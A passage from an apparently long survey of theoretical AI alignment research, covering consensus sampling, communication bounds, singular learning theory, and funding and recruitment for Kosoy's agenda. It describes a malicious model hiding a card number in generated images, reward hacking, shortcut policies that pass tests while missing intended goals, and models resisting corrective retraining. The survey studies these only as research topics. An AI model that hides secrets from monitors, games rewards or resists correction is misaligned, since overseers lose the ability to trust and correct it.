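If two of three models are safe and each gives an output probability 0.001, while the third gives it probability 0.9, the algorithm accepts that output only about once in 300 times. It always accepts an output that all three models give the same probability.

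Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to write the definition down. In each round, the probability of returning a given output is exactly the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives the bound. If the safest models produce a hidden flaw once in a million replies, then with R = 10 the combined system does so at most once in 100,000.

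The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Reducing this bound below 1% requires R = 44, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. For long texts, the overlap may be exponentially small even between harmless models, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. The algorithm is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short answers.

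The same theorem limits how much a malicious model can leak. With R = 10, each reply can carry at most about 3.5 bits of secret information, so leaking a 20-digit card number would take at least 20 replies. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid such a number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return one of those images a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was deliberately easy, because the malicious source assigned zero probability to every image except its own.

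When s = 1, Kalai and colleagues' algorithm returns each output with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2021 does the same with models of a demonstrator, but asks for help where the algorithm abstains. Kalai and colleagues trace their method to a 2023 algorithm for copyright protection and don't mention the imitator in their discussion of related work, so theorists from outside the alignment community seem to have reached the same idea independently.

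### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much humans and AIs have to communicate before they agree. His N agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of M objectives are within ε of each other, with high probability. He proves that in the worst case they need on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

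bits. The bound comes from adding up the cost for every pair of agents and every objective. If one public message could inform everyone at once, the total might grow more slowly with N.

For ten agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, or eight kilobytes, ignoring constants, so the lower bound is no obstacle for small groups with few objectives. For a million people, the formula gives about 83 megabytes per person. Nayebi's upper bound is more worrying because it grows in proportion to the number of possible states, which is 2^100 for the room with 100 lamps.

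Alignment may also require less than agreement, since an assistant can act well for its user without agreeing with them on every estimate. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who exchange opinions about the best action until they agree. This procedure can use arbitrarily many bits, even in some problems that need little communication. A lower bound on the communication needed to reach agreement therefore doesn't automatically apply to alignment.

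The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the space of tasks is large and samples are limited, because a finite sample misses rare states with high losses. Nayebi recommends focusing oversight on the most dangerous cases, much as Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend labelling the outputs that training will favour.

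Nayebi works in machine learning and neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon, so he is less of a mainstream learning theorist than the others. But he did present the work to theorists by posting it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a complexity theory archive. AAAI published it in a special track on AI alignment.

### Workshops at COLT

COLT introduced a day of workshops in 2025. One of them, in Lyon, was the first on the *Foundations of Post-training* (2025), the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Its *Call for abstracts* (2025) listed "computational and statistical foundations of alignment" first among its topics and included fine-tuning algorithms and inference-time methods under that heading. The organisers named on COLT's 2025 website included Dylan Foster, one of the inventors of the decision-estimation coefficient, and Akshay Krishnamurthy.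 Both were co-authors of Huang and colleagues' paper on the weakness of the KL penalty.

The workshop returned in 2026 alongside a new one, *Learning in an Agentic World*, according to COLT's *Workshop Day*. The new workshop covered learning users' preferences from interaction. Its keynote speakers included Maria-Florina Balcan, who spoke about learning to verify a model's chain of reasoning, and Haghtalab, one of COLT's two programme chairs in 2025. Sharma (2026) announced the workshop on a learning theory mailing list and named AI safety among the fields it would bring together. The same month, STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, held a workshop on theory for trustworthy and interpretable AI (*Workshops*, 2026).

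These events are good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of results. For example, submissions to the 2025 post-training workshop were only abstracts of up to a page. "Alignment" there mostly meant improving the training of language models.

### How the questions differ from the older ones

Most of the new questions are much smaller than those in Kosoy's agenda, which needs answers about priors, traps, other agents and human goals before it can provide the guarantee it is meant to produce. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and don't ask how preferences generalise to other prompts. Kalai and colleagues take safe models as given and don't explain how to train one. Nayebi's attempt to bound the difficulty of alignment in general is closest to Kosoy's agenda in ambition.

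The papers also used familiar tools. Distortion has been a standard measure in voting theory since 2006. Collina and colleagues extend Bayesian persuasion, an economic model from 2011 in which an informed party chooses what to reveal. Kalai and colleagues use rejection sampling, and Nayebi builds on work on how quickly people reach agreement by exchanging opinions. A specialist in any of these fields could judge the corresponding paper without first learning a new theory of agents.

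Finite-time guarantees only partly separate the two groups. Consensus sampling has a bound for each reply, and the error terms of Gölz and colleagues shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of users. But Collina and colleagues' main theorems describe an equilibrium without specifying how long a market takes to reach it, while some of the older regret bounds cover finite times.

The clearest difference is in how closely the work connects to current systems. Gölz and colleagues analyse methods that developers use, and their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits one set of scores to the votes of very different users. Consensus sampling requires only sampling from a model and reading its probabilities, and the image experiment took about ten minutes on four GPUs. Nayebi's agents are more abstract.

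The papers gained this relevance partly by leaving out what makes the older problems hard. Gölz and colleagues model a single reply, and Collina and colleagues model a single action after a conversation. Neither model includes traps or lets an AI's actions change the situations it faces later. Kalai and colleagues list repeated interactions, possibly with agents, as a direction for future work.

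## Singular learning theory in alignment research

Some alignment researchers have adopted singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistical theorist Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing. The theory describes models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Daniel Murfet (then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne), Jesse Hoogland and several colleagues have used it to study how networks acquire their behaviour during training.

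### Why counting parameters misleads

Suppose a model predicts y = (a + b)·x. The data can determine the sum a + b but not a and b separately, so the model effectively has one parameter rather than two. Neural networks have far more of this redundancy. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the network's predictions. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter values always give different predictions, and measures complexity as half the number of parameters, d/2, which can greatly overestimate the complexity of a neural network.

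Watanabe replaced d/2 with the learning coefficient, λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version for a single trained network, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Near a minimum of the loss (the model's average prediction error), the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is typically proportional to ε^λ. With two parameters, λ can differ widely:

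| Loss near the minimum | λ | How much the area shrinks if ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 10,000 times |
| (a + b)² | 1/2 | 100 times |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 10 times |

A low local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) means that many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well, so the solution takes fewer bits to specify. Unlike the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which describes a whole hypothesis class, the LLC describes one solution.

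### When the simpler solution wins

A Bayesian learner gives each region of parameter settings a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe proved that after n examples, ignoring smaller terms,

F = n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the loss of the best setting in the region. The second term arises because a setting contributes much only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Such settings fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this volume is λ·ln n.

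Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 30. The learner prefers the solution with the lower free energy:

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 648 | 707 |
| 8,000 | 4,260 | 4,270 |
| 10,000 | 5,284 | 5,276 |

The preference changes abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one at about 9,100 examples. At 8,000 examples, the simple solution is about 19,000 times as probable as the complex one, while at 10,000 examples the complex solution is about 2,700 times as probable.

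The learner also switches to the complex solution later than it should. Watanabe's formula puts the expected error on new data at roughly L + λ/n, which means the complex solution already predicts better after 1,000 examples. The learner stays with the simpler solution for about 8,000 more.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and edge cases, so a model that follows them may be complex. A shortcut that gives the same answers in most training examples could be much simpler. Even if the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, training on finite data might select the shortcut. Two solutions with equal training loss can also behave differently on other inputs, so ordinary tests may not tell them apart. Since developers align models mainly by choosing what to train them on, the paper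 argues that safety requires understanding how data determine which solution training selects.

The argument establishes a possibility. It doesn't show that misaligned solutions are simpler in any real model.

### Estimating the coefficient

Hoogland helped found Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that began with singular learning theory and "developmental interpretability", which studies networks through their development in training. Its researchers needed a way to measure λ, which nobody can calculate exactly for most networks.

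Lau and colleagues estimate it by perturbing the trained weights at random. The sampling method favours weights with low loss and keeps them near their original values. The estimate is

(n / ln n) × (average loss after perturbation − original loss).

With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22. The researchers tested the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. Training loss was close to zero in most of these runs, so the difference would not have been visible from the loss.

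### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about three million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. They marked a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model between boundaries:

| Training steps | Main change |
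|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts using word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some of its attention heads, the components that look back at earlier text, begin to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | "Induction heads" form, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |

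The researchers found no significant change in a fifth stage. Training runs with different random seeds divided into similar stages. A 50,000-parameter model trained on regression problems also developed in stages. It first ignored the examples in its input, then learned from them, and later got worse on unusual inputs while still improving on typical ones.

The researchers call these results case studies and don't claim that changes in the LLC cause the changes in structure. The language model's LLC fell during the third stage, which the theory's standard account doesn't cover. In that account, the learner moves to solutions with lower loss and a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation of such falls as an open problem.

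In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the LLCs of individual attention heads in the same kind of model. Heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves, and in the second layer, heads that memorised more word patterns had higher LLCs. Two induction heads ended training with almost the same LLC, but one had a much higher value when the researchers measured the loss on code. Disabling that head mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supported the view that it had partly specialised in code.

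### A reinforcement learning agent that changes its policy

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents by replacing loss with regret. It proves that an idealised Bayesian learner makes the same kind of trade-off between regret and the LLC, provided that its class of policies contains an optimal one. This suggests that an agent should progress from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones.

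They tested the prediction with an agent that looks for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in the third phase. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

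The middle phase is a small example of the problem that worries alignment researchers. If developers tested the agent only with cheese in the corner, they could mistake an agent that seeks the corner for one that seeks cheese. This agent stopped using the shortcut with more training, but the experiment doesn't show whether a large model would do the same.

### Newer tools and an outside test

By November 2026, researchers had applied LLC estimates and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. One related method measures "susceptibilities". *Structural Inference* (2025), which uses them to interpret small language models, defines a susceptibility as the response of some average property of a model to a small change in the data distribution. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares susceptibilities with a simpler version that perturbs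 the weights with plain Gaussian noise. The simpler version gave much more similar results for different components, so it was less useful for telling them apart. *Patterning* (2026) uses these tools to influence which solution training selects, rather than to interpret models.

The most demanding test comes from researchers outside the group, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with public training checkpoints, learns to match brackets. They first identified the components responsible by intervening on them, then measured the geometry around all 144 of the model's components at 154 points in training.

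Curvature measures how sharply predictions respond to small changes in a component's weights. Changes in curvature tracked changes in the component's causal importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, which doesn't help locate a particular mechanism. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of components already in the bracket-matching circuit.

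### Does the theory apply to real training?

Watanabe's theorem concerns a Bayesian learner that weighs all parameter settings at once. Developers instead use gradient descent, which follows a single path through those settings, and training steps are not equivalent to examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge these differences and treat the similarity between the two processes as a hypothesis.

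Two studies offer some support for the theory. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found abrupt transitions under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Liam Carroll and colleagues found that transformers trained on regression problems first approached a solution with a low local learning coefficient (LLC) and later moved to one with a higher LLC, as the theory would suggest. In that experiment, though, the simpler, low-LLC solution generalised while the more complex one memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

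The estimates are also open to doubt. The method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the accuracy of their values for transformers, but expect the ranking of attention heads to be right. Ji and colleagues make a more serious criticism. In their model, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they restrained the sampler enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected the restraint instead of the data. They avoided this by sampling only within a region where the predictions stay the same.

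It is also unclear whether the LLC adds anything to ordinary measures of curvature. Hoogland and colleagues report that standard curvature statistics did not show clear stage boundaries in their regression model, but Ji and colleagues found that much of the signal in Pythia-1B was visible in curvature alone. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the LLC useful but proposes another measure of volume that needs fewer samples. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for exact values that could help researchers check their samplers, but it works only for models with two parameters.

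Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would fall far short of guaranteeing safety. A sudden rise in the LLC could alert developers that a model had changed, but they would still have to find out what it had learned and whether that was dangerous. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages, so a small but harmful one might go unnoticed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply to doubts about the value of theory with the example of steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error but needed thermodynamics to make safe at extreme pressures. The comparison is a reason to want a theory of training, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory will be good enough.

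In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. According to its launch statement, singular learning theory "cannot itself provide the full picture". Researchers might use the theory to identify when to intervene in training, but they would need other methods to determine what behaviour to aim for. Resolution is trying to prove safety guarantees that rest on assumptions about the training process, not guarantees for neural networks themselves.

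### Who took it up

The group's main papers appeared in mainstream venues, though not at COLT or ALT. In 2025, the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS published the paper by Lau and colleagues, ICLR published the one on attention heads, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the one on training stages.

Watanabe, who invented singular learning theory, has adopted alignment as one of its applications, which is unusually strong uptake. His *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024) has a section on AI alignment that cites several of the group's papers and describes three problems that singularities cause. First, inspecting a network's parameters can't reveal whether it has learned what its designer intended. Second, people can't express their prior knowledge as a distribution over the parameters, because the parameters have no fixed meaning. Third,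 sudden jumps make it hard to tell whether training is going wrong.

Ji and colleagues are the clearest example of independent experimenters taking up the group's method, since they tested and modified it. Among mathematical papers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites the LLC as a tool for studying training and derives new bounds on it. Graziani's *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (2026) calculates the coefficient for certain networks built from polynomials. But mathematicians were calculating learning coefficients long before alignment researchers became interested in them, so such papers are weaker evidence of the group's influence.

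This research has also attracted funding. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with the other $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. The grant covers several approaches, so it can't be counted as support for singular learning theory alone. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier included LLCs and susceptibilities in its call for research on learning theory.

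The LLC can be measured, which probably made a difference. Ji and colleagues could test it on a public model without accepting any argument about misaligned shortcuts, and could show where the usual estimator fails. An outsider can't run a similar experiment on AIXI. The forum essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* similarly argues for studying neural networks instead of agents in general, because if future AIs are also neural networks, researchers can look for the relevant regularities in systems that already exist.

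Measurement is only part of the explanation. Watanabe's theory already had a substantial literature, and applied statisticians were using his 2013 method for estimating free energy, for example in a study of how COVID-19 spreads. Murfet and Hoogland could build on that reputation, while Kosoy had to introduce her own framework. Research on reward identifiability also spread beyond alignment without a new measuring tool, which suggests that starting from a subject other researchers already study can matter as much as having something to measure.

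## Fellowships, prizes and mentorship for mathematicians

Researchers in singular learning theory helped found a nonprofit with a grant of up to $160 million. Kosoy's agenda has had much less money and far fewer people, but since 2022 she has tried to recruit mathematicians through a prize, several mentorship schemes and a small research group.

### A prize with one entry

In September 2022 ALTER, the nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda, to be submitted before October 2023. Kosoy mainly wanted to hire people, and ALTER promised to consider the winners for research positions.

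Entrants could choose from eight topics, including the complexity of planning around traps, mathematical models of value learning, and the behaviour of learning agents in large populations. They had to submit a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and each judge would score each finalist from 0 to 4. A finalist needed at least 12 out of 16 points to win.

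The prize drew only one entry, which wasn't good enough to win. ALTER's example of a result that would have qualified was the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism, with the theorems that Kosoy and Appel had proved about it. A newcomer therefore had about a year to produce something comparable to one of the agenda's main achievements. Kosoy offered to comment on well-written proposals but promised no mentorship, because she wanted to find people who could work with little guidance. The rules also excluded anyone ALTER employed or supported, which probably ruled out some of the people who knew the subject best. The prize clearly failed to attract outsiders, but that is weak evidence about how many could have contributed with more help.

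### Mentorship and teaching

MATS is a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In *Agent foundations track in MATS* (2023), Kosoy invited applicants to work with her that winter. A first group had done so the year before. She linked to three pieces of their work and added that the most impressive one was still unpublished. One member of that group had since taken a long-term position working on the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy had also planned internships in Israel, but postponed them indefinitely because of the war.

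In February 2025 Kosoy proposed a programme of her own. According to *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*, it would have admitted two to four people for three months, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. She didn't require a degree, but applicants needed to have proved non-trivial original theorems and would have to take a mathematics test.

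The projects were much less ambitious than the prize entries. A typical participant would take an existing idea from the agenda and explain it more rigorously in a forum post, perhaps proving some basic results. Even people who already did original research would need a summer for this, which suggests that newcomers have a lot to learn before they can extend the theory. Kosoy had to cancel the programme for lack of funding.

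Kosoy advised those interested to apply instead to PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from many fields whose work bears on intelligent behaviour. In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her there that summer, with nearly the same requirements and projects. Exceptional fellows might then receive a paid fellowship at her own research group, if it had the money. PIBBSS says its past fellows have gone on to places including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Only some of its fellows work on Kosoy's agenda, so this record can't be credited to her mentorship.

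Mathematicians can also learn the subject without winning a place. Kosoy published a reading list in November 2023 and a series of video lectures in October 2024, and planned to teach from both in the 2025 programme. *Announcement learning theory online course* describes a more elementary course of four hours a week for six weeks. The course was open to anyone with the skills of a university mathematics student and began with classical topics such as PAC learning, bandits and MDPs. The lecturer, Gergely, had a mathematics doctorate from Stanford and had worked on the agenda with Kosoy for two years. He is presumably Gergely Szűcs, who applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics.

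### CORAL and the Technion

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). According to her undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, the team consists of her and Appel, and they had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. All except ARIA are closely connected to the effective altruism or AI safety communities.

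The proposal sought a year's funding for a third researcher, who would help write papers on one of three subjects:

- how learning algorithms can exploit the way real-world patterns are built from simpler parts
- how agents can reason about their own thinking
- how agents can learn in a world that contains other agents

Kosoy listed ways the project might fail, and the first two were not finding a suitable person and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough. The proposal raised no money.

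CORAL has nevertheless gained at least one more researcher, Vinayak Pathak, who gave it as his affiliation in his October 2026 paper with Kosoy on efficient learning in robust bandits. Appel didn't come through any of these recruitment schemes, since he and Kosoy published the first posts on infra-Bayesianism two years before the prize. He later helped answer newcomers' questions on a chat server.

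Kosoy is also pursuing the agenda in a mathematics department, as a doctoral student in the group of Shay Moran, a mainstream learning theorist at the Technion in Haifa. She describes her doctoral research and her work at CORAL and ALTER as "one and the same", so a mathematician can work on the agenda for an ordinary academic degree. This is better evidence of academic acceptance than a mentorship scheme that Kosoy runs herself, though a group can accept a student's research topic without using the results.

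Some useful contacts come from outside recruitment. Elliott and colleagues, who extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, thank Kosoy and Hutter for conversations during a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at SMRI, a mathematical research institute in Sydney. ARIA funded their paper too.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered theorists far more money, without requiring them to join an existing agenda. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions. The average is about £450,000 per project, more than CORAL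 spent in a year. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing resources and advice from AISI's researchers.

Learning theory is one of the fund's research areas, and most of the questions AISI lists there concern neural networks. For example, AISI asks how fast a model loses its safety constraints during further training, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate. It also asks whether a method that is honest in all but a small fraction of training cases can keep its error rate that low after deployment.

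Several other questions come directly from Kosoy's work:

- Is there a prior that favours simple hypotheses and for which a computer can find the optimal plan in polynomial time?
- Can an agent keep its regret sublinear when the world contains traps and may lie outside its hypothesis class?
- Can the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, Kosoy's measure of how hard it is to learn sets of correct labels, predict how well a neural network resists attempts to bypass its safety training?
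- Do infra-Bayesian agents settle close to a Nash equilibrium when they keep meeting new opponents?

AISI suggests Kosoy's password game as a test for the second question. Any solution would need a further assumption, such as the presence of a mentor, because of the two-world argument.

A government body with a large budget took the agenda seriously enough to invite research on these questions, but the grants known to have gone to theorists are for other problems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of them. Van Roy's project will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, who works on statistics and optimisation, leads the other project, which will study what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are also taking part in Duchi's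 project.

Van Roy's grant funds research he was already doing. The paper by Marklund and colleagues on how much information a safe proxy needs acknowledges AISI funding but appeared only a month after the institute announced the awards. The grant may have helped them finish or extend the work, but it probably wasn't what first interested them in alignment.

Canada's part of the programme supports two statistical projects at the University of Alberta, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Linglong Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists it. Bei Jiang will estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Like Duchi's project, these are closer to the statistical work on RLHF than to the theory of agents that Kosoy wants.

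The fund's advisers also include theorists such as Shafi Goldwasser, a pioneer of modern cryptography, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. Both told the Alignment Project that they favour its search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason is that a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", which testing alone can't ensure.

It is unclear how long this funding will last. In February 2026 AISI expected to open another round that summer, but the Alignment Project later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. AISI still planned to offer other academic grants.

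### Can many people work on the agenda at once?

Kosoy argues for recruiting on the grounds that the agenda has "many shovel-ready research directions that can be advanced in parallel" and mainly needs more people. The research topics support her argument, since the 2025 call listed nine possible projects and many of the agenda's problems don't depend on one another. For example, Pathak could study the running time of robust bandit algorithms without first settling how an agent should locate its own source code in the universe. Aryal and colleagues likewise built their agent without using the later theory of bandits.

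The research papers are less encouraging. Between May 2024 and October 2026, the agenda produced Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits, the COLT paper on robust decision making, and the papers on ambiguous online learning and efficient robust bandits. Kosoy wrote two of them alone, one with Appel and one with Pathak. Others have written useful forum posts and explanations, but if several researchers were already advancing the agenda in parallel, one would expect more theorems from people working without her.

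A lack of money is part of the reason. The 2025 programme ended before anyone could take part, and the proposal for a third researcher raised no money, so the claim has never had a fair test. But the prize was funded and still drew only one entry. The more likely bottleneck is training, because even if the problems are independent of one another, a newcomer to almost any of them has to learn an unfamiliar theory that very few people can teach. Kosoy planned to do most of the mentoring herself in 2025, which limited the programme to four people. At that rate, even a fully funded programme would take years to produce a research community, unless its graduates began to teach others, as Gergely did.

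### Recruiting when proofs are cheap

AI systems that prove theorems could make a small group more productive. GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, a contribution one might otherwise expect from a third co-author. Such systems could also change what the field needs from recruits. ALTER's prize rewarded theorems that were difficult to prove, and the mentorship projects gave newcomers basic results to work out. Both kinds of work matter less if a machine can supply the proofs.

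*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, a post from the research group AIXI Labs, argues that this won't remove the need for people. It reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked at a recent conference whether any alignment agenda was waiting for the solution to a mathematical problem. The post largely accepts the criticism, arguing that much of the field's mathematics is a way to get ideas and that nobody has explained how a machine that could prove any theorem would by itself lead to safe superintelligence.

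On this view, a machine that only classified conjectures as true or false would help fairly little, because researchers get their next ideas from the proofs. A machine that produced the proofs would help much more, and one that could write a good textbook on any mathematical subject would help even more. Such a textbook would also help with the shortage of teachers, although the post doesn't make this point.

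The main concern about training in the post is that research fellows who only read proofs would get less practice thinking with the theory's concepts than those who write their own. This matters for Kosoy's agenda because its hardest open problems include finding the right definitions. Her conjecture about equivalent goals, for example, failed because of how she had stated it. If people learn to choose better definitions by proving basic theorems, mentors may still have to set exercises that a machine could finish in minutes.

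## Why most learning theorists did not take up the agenda

Few learning theorists have shown much interest in Kosoy's or Hutter's research programmes, and money and mentors help only if people want to join. Possible reasons include unfamiliar notation and doubts about whether the theory of ideal agents applies to neural networks.

### Who used the results

Because citation totals are a poor measure of uptake, the table gives the clearest example of other people using each of eight works.

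| Work | Where it appeared | Clearest use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy on agents with a mentor (2019) | ICLR workshop | *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* cites it, and Plaut and colleagues compare their bounds with it, but both groups work on alignment |
| Cohen and Hutter on pessimism (2020) | COLT | Bengio and colleagues built on it, with Cohen as a joint first author |
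| Kosoy and Appel on infra-Bayesianism (2020) | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Aryal and colleagues implemented it, mostly through a mentorship programme |
| Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking (2022) | NeurIPS | Researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford corrected and extended a theorem |
| Skalse and colleagues on reward identifiability (2022) | ICML, 2023 | Researchers studying the sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning discuss its results |
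| Zhu and colleagues on RLHF (2023) | ICML | Many theorists study the same problem of learning from comparisons |
| Appel and Kosoy on robust decisions (2025) | COLT | Kosoy and Pathak extended the research to efficient algorithms |
| Plaut and colleagues on asking for help (2025) | *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026 | No clear case outside the group |

The last two works are too recent to judge fairly. Of the older works, those on the theory of agents have found little use outside alignment, even when COLT published them. The works that spread further are about ordinary MDPs or human comparisons. Alignment researchers wrote two of these, so outsiders do not avoid everything from that field.

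### What reviewers said in 2016

People rarely publish their reasons for ignoring a research programme. The closest thing to direct testimony is a set of anonymous reviews from 2016, two years before Kosoy set out her agenda. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned them while deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A few reviews can't show what learning theorists in general thought, so any explanation that covers the whole field is partly conjecture.

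MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five recent results it considered especially noteworthy, including an unpublished draft by Kosoy. Eight academics and four technical advisers took part in the assessment. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative".

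Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy didn't publish. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had predicted a similar response. He expected most readers to give up on the draft because it was unfinished and hard to follow, but thought those who understood it would find it promising. He later published these predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

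Two of the other papers were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out. Someone with no time to calculate a distant digit of π might reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit already follows from the definition of π.

The first paper, *Inductive Coherence*, gives an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements respect the logical relations between them and converge in the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer saw no reason why the paper's chosen properties were the right ones, and pointed out that someone who has to decide early can't tell how far the current estimate is from its final value. Another wanted natural examples in which the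 algorithm did better than earlier constructions, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness.

The second paper is closer to learning theory. It studies how to combine predictors when the true outcomes arrive after delays that can grow without limit, as they might if each outcome takes longer to compute than the last. One reviewer thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". Another, who listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and related problems, thought an expert would need a couple of weeks. This reviewer also found gaps in the proof and asked why the paper didn't use the simplest standard method, which gives each predictor a weight that falls exponentially with its past errors.

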